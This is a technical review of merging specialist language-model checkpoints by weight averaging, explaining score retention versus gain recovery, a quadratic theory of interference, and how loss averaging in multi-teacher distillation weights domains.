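# Averaging the weights of domain specialists: how much skill survives, compared with distilling one generalist

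## Specialist checkpoints, weight averaging and distillation

Model merging combines several trained neural networks into one by arithmetic on their parameters, most simply by averaging them. Developers of language models use it to build one model that is good at mathematics, code and following instructions. They train a separate copy of the model for each domain, then average the copies. The main alternatives are to train a single model on the pooled data from all the domains, or to use distillation, in which one model learns to imitate the outputs of another. Published figures for how much of each copy's skill survives averaging range from less than half to nearly all, partly because researchers measure survival in two different ways.

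### Starting checkpoints and specialists

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. The model in Cohere's *Command A* (2025) has 111 billion of them. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the parameters at one point in training. Training starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over trillions of tokens of text. Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers to prompts. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers and a program checks them, for instance by running unit tests on code. Training then makes the answers that pass more likely.

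A specialist is a copy of a model trained further on one domain. Many papers call specialists "experts", a word also used for the interchangeable blocks inside a mixture-of-experts network. The starting checkpoint is the saved model from which all the specialists in a merge are trained. A generalist is one model trained on a mix of data from all the domains, and a domain's mixing proportion is its share of that data.

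One advantage of specialists is that separate teams can each use the training method that suits their domain and combine the results afterwards. Cohere used this approach, called decentralised post-training, for Command A. He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *MergeBench* that reasoning responds well to reinforcement learning while instruction-following benefits from training on human preferences, and that the two procedures are hard to combine in one run.

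### The arithmetic of merging

Linear merging is a weighted average of checkpoints. Hauzenberger, Schmidinger and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures*, write it in its standard form:

θ_merged = Σ λᵢ θᵢ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ λᵢ = 1

θᵢ stands for all the parameters of specialist i, and λᵢ is its merge weight. Merging works parameter by parameter, so the specialists must share an architecture. For one model based on Meta's Llama 3.1, Hauzenberger and colleagues gave the mathematics and code specialists a weight of 0.35 each, the science specialist 0.20 and the chat specialist 0.10.

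A second way of writing the same average shows what it does to each specialist. Let θ₀ be the starting checkpoint, and let the task vector τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀ hold every change that fine-tuning made to specialist i. Substituting θ₀ + τᵢ for θᵢ, and using the fact that the merge weights sum to one, gives

θ_merged = θ₀ + Σ λᵢ τᵢ

The merged model is the starting checkpoint plus each specialist's changes, scaled down. In the Llama merge, the chat specialist's changes are scaled to a tenth of their original size. With eight specialists and equal weights, each specialist's changes are scaled to an eighth. A merged model can still keep much of the specialists' skill, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

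Task arithmetic drops the condition that the averaging coefficients sum to one. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) compute θ₀ + λ Σ τᵢ, where a single factor λ, chosen using held-out data, scales the sum of the task vectors. Setting λ to one divided by the number of specialists gives the plain average. With eight specialists and λ = 0.4, the coefficients on the task vectors sum to 3.2, which gives a model that no average of the checkpoints could produce.

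Whether task arithmetic beats plain averaging can depend on the scale, λ. In *TIES-Merging*, Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) merged specialist versions of ViT-B/32, a small image model. The plain average scored 65.8. Task arithmetic scored 60.4 at the recommended λ of 0.4 and 70.1 after they tuned λ on validation data.

Other methods change the task vectors before adding them, or change the path between the models. TIES sets all but the largest changes in each task vector to zero, picks for each parameter the sign with the greater total magnitude across specialists, and averages only the values that have that sign. DARE deletes entries of each task vector at random and scales up the rest to compensate. SLERP, or spherical linear interpolation, moves between two sets of weights along an arc instead of a straight line, because a straight-line average of weights that point in nearly opposite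 directions can be very small (*Collective Model Intelligence Requires Compatible Specialization*, 2024). SLERP takes two models at a time, so *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) and other papers apply it to pairs in sequence to merge more than two.

TIES targets interference, the loss of skill in one domain caused by parameter changes made for another. If mathematics training raises a parameter by 0.3 and code training lowers it by 0.3, averaging cancels both changes and returns the parameter to its starting value.

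### Early work, 2022 to 2023

*Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), the paper that made weight averaging popular, fine-tuned the image model CLIP 72 times on the same task, ImageNet classification, varying settings such as the learning rate. Averaging all 72 models gave 79.97% accuracy, slightly below the best single model's 80.38%. A "greedy soup", which adds a model to the average only if that does not lower accuracy on held-out data, reached 81.03%. Later papers cite this work as the source of linear merging for specialists, but averaging models trained on the same task is much easier than merging specialists from different domains.

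Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Branch-Train-Merge*, did train on separate domains, among them court opinions and web text. They trained one language model for a while on mixed data, copied it, and trained each copy on a single domain. By "merge" they meant adding the finished copy to a collection, whose members could then pool their predictions. Averaging the parameters into one model was a second option, and its results need careful reading. The measure was perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. At 1.3 billion parameters, on the eight training domains:

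| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 18.0 |
| Ordinary model trained on all domains, same number of updates | 14.2 |
| Average with weights fitted to the domain under test | 13.4 |
| Pooled predictions of all specialists | 13.0 |

The averages that beat the ordinary model used different merge weights for each test domain. The equal-weight average, a single fixed model, clearly did worse than the ordinary model. Li and colleagues also tried averaging copies that started from the same random weights with no period of joint training, and got perplexities in the thousands. The starting checkpoint therefore has to be a trained model. A follow-up, *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024), kept the specialists' feed-forward layers separate in a mixture-of-experts network and averaged only the remaining layers.

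In late 2022, Ilharco and colleagues introduced task vectors and arithmetic on them, and Yadav and colleagues followed with the TIES merging method in mid-2023. In the 2023 experiments on the larger image model, ViT-L/14, the separate specialists averaged 94.2% accuracy, a generalist trained on all the tasks together averaged 93.5%, and the TIES merge averaged 86.0%. The generalist was barely weaker than the specialists, and merging was a substitute for it that needed less compute. Later advocates of merging sometimes overlook this comparison.

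### Distillation from one teacher or several

Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model's probabilities. At every position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The teacher's probabilities carry more information than the correct token alone, because they also show how plausible each of the other tokens was.

The usual measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two lists of probabilities p and q over the same tokens v,

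KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) log [ p(v) / q(v) ]

KL divergence is zero when the lists agree and grows as they differ. Its value depends on the order of p and q. Forward KL puts the teacher first and penalises the student for giving low probability to tokens that the teacher rates as likely. Reverse KL puts the student first and penalises it for giving high probability to tokens that the teacher rates as unlikely, which is why *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) describes it as generally preferred for models that generate text.

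Suppose the next token is the answer to a sum. The teacher gives "4" a probability of 0.9 and "5" a probability of 0.1, while the student gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The reverse KL is 0.6 log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31 with natural logarithms. Computing this over a full vocabulary takes a lot of compute, and *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) lists two versions that take less. One uses only a subset of tokens, and the other uses only the token the student wrote. In the single-token version, the feedback is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. This is log 0.1 − log 0.4, or about −1.39, if the student wrote "5", and about +0.41 if it wrote "4". The average feedback, weighted by how often the student writes each token, is about −0.31, which is the reverse KL with its sign flipped.

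Distillation methods also differ in where the text given to the teacher and student comes from. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) describes offline distillation as using a fixed collection of text, either the original training data or answers the teacher generated earlier. Hauzenberger and colleagues distill offline, with a loss that gives a weight of 0.9 to predicting the next token in the data and 0.1 to a KL term over the teacher's 256 most probable tokens. They can compute these teacher outputs once and store them, so the teacher doesn't have to run during training.

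In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token, because a student trained only on good text never practises continuing from its own mistakes. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, describe this problem as a mismatch between fixed demonstrations and the preceding text a model encounters in use. An early experiment in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) used a teacher that solved 20.5% of a set of school mathematics problems and a student of the same size that solved 14.4%. The distilled students scored higher than their teacher, and training on the student's own answers worked best.

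Multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) sends each prompt to the specialist for its domain, which acts as the teacher and scores the student's answer. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) minimise the reverse KL between the student and the teacher for that prompt, averaged over every token the student wrote in the batch. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a variant that combines the teacher's feedback with a reward for the finished answer. Because only one teacher scores each answer, adding teachers increases storage but not scoring work. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes keeping twelve teachers of 250 billion parameters each in ordinary memory and swapping them onto the accelerator chips one at a time.

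### Three routes to one multi-domain model

A developer who wants a single model for mathematics, code and chat can merge specialists, train a generalist on mixed data, or train specialists and distil them into one student.

Merging in its basic form needs only the finished checkpoints and no further training. A team can improve one specialist and merge again without touching the others. However, no step trains the merged model itself to behave well. This is the main objection Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) raise in *P²-MOPD*, because it leaves the model's quality without a guarantee.

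Training a generalist supervises the final model on every domain, but it requires all the data to be available together and the mixing proportions to be chosen in advance. The training can be ordinary fine-tuning or multi-task distillation, in which a student imitates a teacher on data from several domains at once. Hauzenberger and colleagues compared merged specialists with a generalist trained by multi-task distillation and found the generalist weaker. Their explanation, which is separate from the measured result, is that the generalist received fewer updates on specialised data.

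Distilling from specialists takes the most training, since developers must train the specialists and then the student. It can be done offline, and Hauzenberger and colleagues say the developers of DeepSeek-V3.2 did this by collecting answers from specialists and fine-tuning one model on them. It can also take the form of MOPD, which Chang and colleagues combine with merging by starting the student from a merge of the specialists.

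"Distilled" therefore has two meanings in this literature. A distilled generalist may learn all domains from a single teacher, with no specialists involved, while an MOPD student learns each domain from a specialist teacher. Results showing that a merge outperforms the single-teacher generalist are weak evidence that it would also outperform an MOPD student.

### Score retention and gain recovery

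Score retention is the merged model's score divided by the specialist's score on the specialist's own domain. Gain recovery is the share of the specialist's improvement over the starting checkpoint that the merged model keeps:

gain recovery = (merge − start) / (specialist − start)

In an invented case, the starting checkpoint scores 60 on a mathematics test, the specialist 70 and the merge 62. Score retention is 62/70, or 89%, while gain recovery is 2/10, or 20%. Score retention overstates how much specialist skill survives, because even the starting checkpoint, with no specialist training, has a score retention of 86%.

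Real results can diverge in the same way. Chang and colleagues merged five specialists of a model that handles images and text, with equal weights and DARE applied first, so the merge was not purely linear. Their scores give the following:

| Domain | Start | Specialist | Merge | Score retention | Gain recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | 58.3 | 72.9 | 67.5 | 93% | 63% |
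| Questions about images | 58.2 | 66.4 | 62.3 | 94% | 50% |
| Documents and charts | 71.8 | 79.6 | 77.0 | 97% | 67% |
| Locating items on a screen | 51.3 | 79.7 | 77.0 | 97% | 90% |
| Embodied understanding | 51.0 | 56.0 | 54.3 | 97% | 66% |
| Average score | 58.1 | 70.9 | 67.6 | 95% | 74% |

Score retention varies little across the five domains, while gain recovery ranges from 50% to 90%. Averaging the five recoveries gives 67%, while calculating recovery from the average scores gives 74%. Two of the specialists, for documents and for screens, had trained on data from several domains before specialising, which may have made the merge look better than it would with narrower specialists.

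Gain recovery is unreliable when a specialist has improved only slightly, because the formula divides by that small improvement and magnifies noise. Chang and colleagues found that re-running the same test could move a domain's score by up to 0.7 points. The specialist in embodied understanding gained only 5 points, so a 0.7-point shift in the merge's score changes gain recovery by 14 percentage points.

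Authors use several names for these measures. Ilharco and colleagues' "normalized accuracy" and He and colleagues' "normalized performance" are both score retention. Ilharco and colleagues report 98.9% retention for merges of two image specialists and 91.2% for their best merge of all eight. Those results are better than the same percentages would be in the invented case, because their starting models scored only about 54% to 69% of what the specialists did. Wang and colleagues use "recovery" for the share of the gap between the starting checkpoint and the teachers that a model closes, and their equal-weight merge closed less than half of it. Despite its name, Hauzenberger and colleagues' "teacher-recovery rate" is a plain ratio of scores, and it divides by the original teacher's score, not the specialist's.

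A claim that a merge "keeps 95%" is hard to interpret without knowing which measure the figure uses and, if it is a ratio of scores, what the starting checkpoint scored before specialist training.

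## Theory: how much of a skill an average of weights can keep

Simple calculus gives a rough prediction of how much of each specialist's gain survives averaging, based on the merge weights and how the specialists' changes overlap. Averaging doesn't work at all for most pairs of neural networks, so the prediction assumes that the checkpoints lie close together in a region where it does.

### Why averaging unrelated networks fails

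Two networks can compute the same function with different parameters. Suppose a network has one input, x, and two hidden units. Each unit multiplies x by one number, replaces the result with zero if it is negative, and multiplies what remains by a second number. The network's output is the sum of the two units. If both numbers are 1 in the first unit and −1 in the second, the output always equals x. Swapping the two units changes the parameters but not the output. But averaging the parameters of the original and swapped networks makes every parameter zero, so the averaged network always outputs zero.

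Real networks have thousands of interchangeable units in each layer, and two training runs from different random starts are unlikely to put them in the same order. Averaging the weights then blends units that do unrelated jobs. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that the loss halfway along the straight line between two independently trained networks is often far higher than at either end. Loss is the quantity that training reduces, and for a language model it is typically the average negative log-probability of the correct next token. Curved paths of low loss may exist between the two networks, but they don't help with merging, because the average of two models always lies on the straight line.

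The height of this obstacle is called the loss barrier, which *BUMP* (2026) defines as the highest loss along the line minus the mean loss at the two ends. When the barrier is close to zero, the two networks have linear mode connectivity. According to *BUMP*, Ainsworth and colleagues removed the barrier between independently trained networks in 2023 by reordering the neurons of one to match the other. Language models have symmetries besides reordering, so *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) also learns rotations and other invertible transformations of their internal representations to align independently trained models.

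Specialists fine-tuned from the same checkpoint usually need no such alignment, because each unit starts with the same function in every copy and roughly keeps it if fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly.

### Evidence for linear mode connectivity

The standard reference is a 2020 paper by Frankle and colleagues, which found that a straight path of nearly constant loss can join two networks that share a short first stage of training and then train separately, according to *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024). Without that shared stage, such paths occur only occasionally. *Recyclable Tuning for Continual Pre-training* (2023) therefore treats a straight path as a sign that both networks are in the same basin, a single connected region of low loss.

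Later work on language models mostly agrees. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned from one pre-trained checkpoint have considerably stronger linear connectivity than models trained independently, and also lie closer together. *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (Choi and Kim, 2026) reports a barrier of exactly zero on all ten paths tested between four fine-tuned copies of an image-and-text model and their merge. Li and colleagues' failure to average copies with no period of joint training fits this pattern.

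Connectivity alone doesn't guarantee that an average of specialists keeps most of each one's skill. The idea originally applied to two networks that are both good at the same task. A code specialist may be no better at mathematics than the starting checkpoint, in which case the loss on mathematics has to rise somewhere between the mathematics specialist and the code specialist. A zero barrier means only that the mathematics loss of the model halfway between them is no higher than the mean of their two losses. If the code specialist matches the starting checkpoint on mathematics, an equal average with a zero barrier keeps at least half of the mathematics specialist's loss reduction, and possibly much more.

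### The quadratic approximation

A more precise estimate comes from treating the basin as a smooth bowl. Moayedikia (2026), in *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models*, and Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *USA*, derive the same expression. The first step is to write down how far merging moves the parameters away from specialist i:

d = θ_merged − θᵢ = −(1 − λᵢ) τᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ λⱼ τⱼ

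The first term undoes part of the specialist's own training, or three quarters of it when the merge weight is 0.25. The second term adds the scaled-down changes of the other specialists.

Let Lᵢ be the loss on domain i. For a small displacement d, the loss of the merged model is approximately

Lᵢ(θᵢ + d) ≈ Lᵢ(θᵢ) + gᵢᵀd + ½ dᵀHᵢd

Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss at the specialist and Hᵢ is its curvature, the matrix of second derivatives, also known as the Hessian. The product dᵀHᵢd squares the displacement and weights each direction by its curvature. Moving along a flat direction costs almost nothing, while moving the same distance along a steeply curved one costs a lot. If training has brought the specialist to a minimum of its loss, the slope is zero. That leaves

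extra loss on domain i ≈ ½ dᵀHᵢd

The same formula gives the value of the specialist's training. The starting checkpoint is a displacement of −τᵢ away from the specialist, so training reduced the loss by ½ τᵢᵀHᵢτᵢ. Now suppose that the other specialists' changes lie entirely in directions that are flat for domain i. Only the first term of d matters, and the extra loss is (1 − λᵢ)² times the original reduction. The merge therefore keeps

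share of loss reduction kept = 1 − (1 − λᵢ)²

This is gain recovery, measured in loss instead of benchmark scores. It comes to about 58% at a merge weight of 0.35, 44% at 0.25 and 31% at one sixth. These percentages, like the other worked examples below that name no source, are this report's own calculations, not experimental results.

The share kept is larger than the merge weight because the bowl is steepest near the starting checkpoint and flattens towards the minimum. The first quarter of the distance to the minimum brings 44% of the benefit, and the last quarter only 6%. For the weights that Hauzenberger and colleagues gave their Llama specialists, the formula predicts that mathematics and code each keep 58%, science 36% and chat 19%.

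### Overlapping and conflicting changes

The other specialists' changes are rarely irrelevant to domain i. Write s for their weighted sum, Σⱼ≠ᵢ λⱼτⱼ. Moayedikia expands dᵀHᵢd into three terms:

| Term | Formula | Effect on domain i |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage | (1 − λᵢ)² τᵢᵀHᵢτᵢ | Raises the loss, whatever the other specialists do |
| Overlap | sᵀHᵢs | Raises the loss if the others move in directions that matter to domain i |
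| Alignment | −2(1 − λᵢ) τᵢᵀHᵢs | Lowers the loss if the others move the same way as specialist i, and raises it if they move the opposite way |

Only the last two terms are interference in the usual sense. Shrinkage alone removes 56% of the loss reduction from a specialist with a merge weight of 0.25, although papers often attribute all lost skill to interference. Methods that resolve conflicts between task vectors cannot recover what shrinkage removes unless they also scale up the weight changes.

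Suppose four specialists each have a merge weight of 0.25, and the three others besides specialist i each made 20% of the change that specialist i made. Their contributions replace some of what shrinkage removed, which raises the share kept from 44% to 64%. If each instead moved 20% as far in the opposite direction, the share falls to 19%. At one third as far in the opposite direction, it reaches zero, and beyond that the merged model is worse on domain i than the starting checkpoint.

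Changes at right angles to specialist i's can also harm performance on domain i. Suppose specialist i moved a distance of 1 along a direction with curvature 1, which reduced its loss by 0.5. Another specialist moved only 0.3 at right angles to this, but domain i's curvature in that direction is 100. An equal average of the two moves the model 0.15 in that direction and adds 1.125 to domain i's loss, more than twice the reduction specialist i had achieved. Moayedikia concludes that having task vectors at right angles is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good merge. The relevant angle is the one measured with the curvature, which can't be determined from the parameters alone.

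This helps to explain why comparing signs parameter by parameter, as TIES does, is a poor guide to damage. When Zhong and colleagues merged specialists for mathematics, science and code, agreement in sign did not separate the pairs that merged well from those that merged badly. Pairs did worse when both specialists had changed the same parameters by similar amounts, whether or not the signs agreed, than when they had changed mostly different ones. The arithmetic they describe would suggest that agreement helps. In an equal average of two models, a parameter that both specialists changed identically isn't displaced at all, while one that they changed by equal and opposite amounts is displaced by the full size of each specialist's change. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) found that measures of sign conflict pointed in the wrong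 direction when used to predict which merges would fail.

### Number of specialists

With equal weights, adding specialists lowers each one's merge weight and increases shrinkage. How much this matters depends on what the specialists have in common. Suppose there are K specialists whose task vectors are equally long, and every pair has the same overlap c, with lengths and overlaps both measured using domain i's curvature. An overlap of 1 means identical changes and 0 means changes at right angles. The formula then simplifies to

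share kept = 1/K + (1 − 1/K) c

| Specialists | Others have no effect on domain i | Overlap 0.5 | Overlap 0 | Overlap −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 50% | 45% |
| 3 | 56% | 67% | 33% | 27% |
| 4 | 44% | 63% | 25% | 18% |
| 6 | 31% | 58% | 17% | 8% |
| 8 | 23% | 56% | 13% | 4% |

Even when the overlap is zero, the other specialists harm performance on domain i, because they still move the model in directions that domain i is sensitive to. As the number of specialists grows, the share kept falls towards c, so a merge of many specialists keeps what their training had in common but loses most of what was particular to each.

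The largest study of the number of specialists seems at first to contradict this. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, built 10,866 merged models from specialists in nine domains, using base models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They found that loss falls as more specialists join the merge, following a curve of the form

average loss = floor + A / (k + b)

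where k is the number of specialists, A sets the size of the improvement still available, and b is a small correction. Merging six of the nine brought 90% of the total improvement. Their derivation uses the same quadratic expansion. Averaging k task vectors chosen at random divides their variance by k, and the curvature turns that smaller variance into lower loss.

The two results measure different things. Wang, Gu and colleagues averaged the loss over all possible sets of k specialists, so at k = 1 the model under test was usually a specialist in some other domain. In an example with nine domains that have the same curvature and an overlap of 0.3 between every pair, a single specialist keeps 100% of the loss reduction in its own domain but is worse than the starting checkpoint in each of the other eight. The share it keeps averages −24% across all nine domains. A merge of all nine specialists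 keeps 38% in every domain, so the average rises from −24% to 38%, along a curve in 1/k, while each specialist's retention of its own skill falls from 100% to 38%. The scaling law is therefore good evidence that adding specialists makes a better all-round model, but it doesn't show that specialists keep their skills in large merges.

### Merge weights

Raising a specialist's merge weight brings diminishing returns. If the other specialists have no effect on its domain, going from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the share kept by 17 percentage points, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 increases it by 3. Among domains with equally large loss reductions, equal weights therefore give the highest average share kept. Favouring one domain lowers the share kept mainly in the domains whose weights were already small.

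Moayedikia also proves that, under the quadratic approximation, the loss added in the worst-affected domain is a convex function of the merge weights. Any local minimum is therefore a global one, so a standard optimiser can find the best merge weights without building and testing each candidate merge. The curvature is hard to obtain, however, because a language model's Hessian is far too large to compute in full, so any practical method has to use a crude substitute.

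Merge weights that sum to one are not always the best choice. Suppose every task vector gets the same coefficient λ, as in task arithmetic. If the specialists have no effect on one another's domains, the share kept is 2λ − λ², which reaches 100% at λ = 1, where all the changes are added in full. If the task vectors are equally long and have zero overlap, the share is 2λ − Kλ², which is highest at λ = 1/K, the plain average. With eight specialists and λ = 0.4, the share is 64% in the first case and −48% in the second. The best scale depends on how much the specialists interfere, so it is a good idea to choose it on held-out data, as Ilharco and colleagues did.

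### Distance from the starting checkpoint

As long as the quadratic approximation holds, doubling every task vector doesn't change the share of the skill kept, because the loss reduction and the extra loss from merging both quadruple.

How much skill each specialist keeps depends on how far each one moved from the starting checkpoint. Suppose two specialists have equal merge weights, and their task vectors have zero overlap but both affect the loss in both domains. If the vectors are equally long, each specialist keeps 50% of its loss reduction. If one is three times as long as the other and the curvature is the same in both domains, the specialist with the longer vector keeps 72%. The other drops to −150%, which means the merge is much worse in its domain than the starting checkpoint.

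Differences of this size are realistic when specialists come from different training methods. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning typically moved the parameters of an eight-billion-parameter model 3 to 7 times as far as reinforcement learning. These distances are not weighted by curvature, so the extra movement may be in harmless directions. Still, a team that averages a chat specialist trained with supervised fine-tuning and a mathematics specialist trained with reinforcement learning has reason to check the lengths of the task vectors first. Lee and colleagues scale the longer vectors down to match the shortest before averaging.

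### Where the approximation fails

The expansion leaves out terms that grow with the cube of the displacement, so it becomes less accurate as specialists move further away. Moayedikia measured the error on a classifier with 15 parameters, few enough that the curvature could be computed exactly. Starting from one specialist, he added increasing amounts of another's task vector and compared the predicted extra loss with the true one. The median error was 3% when he added a tenth of the vector, 14% for half, 22% for all of it and 38% for twice its length.

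Language models can fail much more abruptly. Lee and colleagues merged the mathematics and coding versions of Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with about seven billion parameters. On school mathematics problems, the two specialists scored 84.4% and 81.8%, but the merge scored only 22.0%. Lee and colleagues had halved the averaged change before adding it to the base model, which should have made the merge safer. A merge that lay between good models in one smooth basin would not score so badly, so the specialists appear to have moved too far apart to share a basin, despite their common ancestor.

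The outcomes were also close to all-or-nothing. Of 22 merges across four model families, seven fell far below the base model and fifteen stayed near or above it. Lee and colleagues predicted most of the failures from the parameters alone, using a score that rises with the variance of the task vectors across specialists and with the coefficient that multiplies their average. A threshold on this score flagged five of the seven failures and none of the other fifteen merges. They then correctly predicted, in advance, the outcomes of twelve out of fourteen further merges, including one pair that became unmergeable after more training at a higher learning rate. Specialists that start from the same checkpoint are therefore likely to share a basin, but training can move them out of it.

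The approximation also assumes that each specialist sits at a minimum of its loss, which would mean that merging could never improve a specialist in its own domain. In practice, it often does. Moayedikia fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, on four language-understanding tasks and merged the resulting models in pairs. In 73 of 240 evaluations, the merged model had a lower validation loss than the specialist. When Zhong and colleagues averaged mathematics and code specialists of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the mathematics score rose from the specialist's 35.5 to 39.0 and the code score from 30.3 to 33.0. Averaging the mathematics and science specialists lowered both scores.

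This can happen in at least two ways. If a specialist stopped training early, its loss still slopes downhill, and another specialist's changes may lower it further. If a specialist trained for too long, it may have passed the point that is best for new data, and shrinkage then pulls it back. If it overshot by a quarter, a merge weight of 0.8 returns it to the best point. In both cases the slope term gᵢᵀd is no longer zero, and for small displacements it outweighs the curvature term. Training methods that deliberately hold a specialist near the starting checkpoint also create such a slope. In Moayedikia's small classifier, a strong penalty on movement made the slope term more than five times as large as the curvature term.

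The BERT experiment also directly tested whether curvature predicts the damage from merging, and it did so only weakly. Predictions that used curvature had a rank correlation of 0.30 with the observed extra loss, compared with 0.39 for the plain squared distance between the merge and the specialist. Most of the curvature-based correlation came from the difference between merges that used half of each task vector, which on average added no loss, and merges that used all of it, which added a lot. Moayedikia estimated the curvature from statistics that the training algorithm keeps for each parameter separately, which may be too crude. The experiment does not show whether the estimate or the quadratic approximation was at fault.

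Benchmark scores don't move in proportion to loss. If merging lowers the probability of the right answer to a two-way question from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss on that answer rises almost fivefold, from 0.11 to 0.51, but a model that picks the likelier option still scores the same. In long chains of reasoning, however, small drops in accuracy compound. If a problem takes 20 steps, all of which must be correct, and the starting checkpoint gets each step right 95% of the time, the specialist 99% and the merge 97%, then the merge keeps half of the improvement per step but only 40% of the improvement in the share of problems solved. In tests by Wang, Gu and colleagues, benchmark scores levelled off after about three specialists, while the loss kept falling.

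At a merge weight of one fifth, with no help or harm from the other specialists, the simple formula predicts that each specialist keeps 36% of its loss reduction. The five-specialist merge by Chang and colleagues kept 74% on average, measured in benchmark scores. The equal-overlap formula gives 74% if the overlap is about 0.68. Overlap that large is possible, since two of the specialists had trained on data from several domains, but benchmark scores that barely change when loss rises moderately would produce the same figure.

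## Theory: how mixed-data distillation divides training between domains

Hauzenberger and colleagues pointed to fewer updates on specialised data to explain why their generalist was weaker than their merge. An update is one adjustment of the parameters, computed from a batch of training examples. "Fewer updates" can mean at least four things, and a domain that does well on one of these measures can do badly on another.

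### Four ways to count a domain's training

Suppose training lasts T updates, and every batch contains nᵢ answers from domain i, averaging aᵢ tokens each. Let gᵢ be the gradient of domain i's loss, which points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest. The learning rate η sets the size of each update.

| Quantity | Formula for domain i |
|---|---|
| Total tokens | T nᵢ aᵢ |
| Share of each batch | nᵢ / Σ nⱼ |
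| Share of the loss, averaged over tokens | sᵢ = nᵢaᵢ / Σ nⱼaⱼ |
| Change in the domain's loss from one update | −η (sᵢ gᵢᵀgᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ sⱼ gᵢᵀgⱼ) |

The last formula holds for small steps of plain gradient descent. Its first term is the progress a domain makes from its own examples. The second is the effect of the other domains, which helps if their gradients point the same way as gᵢ and hurts if they point the opposite way.

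Total tokens cannot explain Hauzenberger and colleagues' result. Their generalist trained on 20 billion tokens, a quarter from each domain, so it saw about 5 billion tokens per domain, as many as each specialist did. If the explanation is right, the shortfall must be in one of the other three quantities.

An equal share of the loss doesn't guarantee that the model improves in a domain. Suppose mathematics and code each supply half the loss, code's gradient is four times as long, and the two gradients partly oppose each other, with a cosine of −0.5. The bracket for mathematics is then 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, so every update makes the model worse at mathematics.

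Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) found gradients of such unequal size in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on four tasks, sampled equally often. The squared length of the code gradient was up to 15 times that of the mathematics gradient, yet code was among the tasks that improved least. Answer length did not explain the difference. Sampling tasks with large gradients more often lowered average accuracy from 62.0% to 60.5%. Wu and colleagues did not test distillation, where gradients may behave differently.

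### Long answers and the loss

If a training program averages the loss over all tokens in a batch, domains with long answers get more weight. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, used MOPD to combine six specialists of a model that handles text, images and video. They report how long the starting checkpoint's answers were in each domain. With the same number of prompts from every domain, those lengths give the following shares of the loss, against an equal share of 17%:

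| Domain | Average answer, tokens | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | 5,500 | 30% |
| Agentic business tasks | 5,400 | 30% |
| Instruction following | 2,800 | 15% |
| Business understanding | 2,000 | 11% |
| Domain reasoning | 1,300 | 7% |
| Perception | 1,100 | 6% |

In agentic tasks, the model uses tools over several turns. General reasoning gets five times the weight of perception only because its answers are five times as long. Each domain's weight also changes during training as the student's answers get longer or shorter.

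### Averaging per answer and per teacher

Liang and colleagues correct this by averaging first over the tokens of each answer, then over the answers assigned to each teacher, and then over the teachers. Every teacher then has the same weight, however long its answers are and however many prompts it gets. If all teachers get equally many prompts, the last step changes nothing, and averaging within each answer removes the effect of length. The drawback is that a token in a 5,500-token answer counts for a fifth as much as one in a 1,100-token answer.

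Liang and colleagues tested several ways of combining the loss, keeping the specialists and the training budget fixed. Gain recovery covers all six domains, and the other columns give scores in four of them:

| Method | Gain recovery | Perception | Agentic | General reasoning | Domain reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 0% | 59.3 | 72.9 | 75.3 | 64.5 |
| Average over all tokens | 60.7% | 61.9 | 71.3 | 76.3 | 68.0 |
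| Average over each teacher's tokens, then over teachers | 76.0% | 62.3 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 67.6 |
| Fewer prompts for domains with long answers | 88.3% | 62.4 | 74.0 | 75.7 | 69.8 |
| Average per answer, then per teacher | 91.3% | 62.2 | 74.4 | 76.8 | 69.7 |
| Specialists | 100% | 61.6 | 74.6 | 79.2 | 69.6 |

Changing only how the loss is averaged moves gain recovery by 30.6 points, but domains with larger shares don't consistently score higher. Perception has the smallest share under the plain token average and still beats its specialist. Agentic tasks end up below the starting checkpoint despite having nearly the largest share, and they account for almost half of all the points lost relative to the best method.

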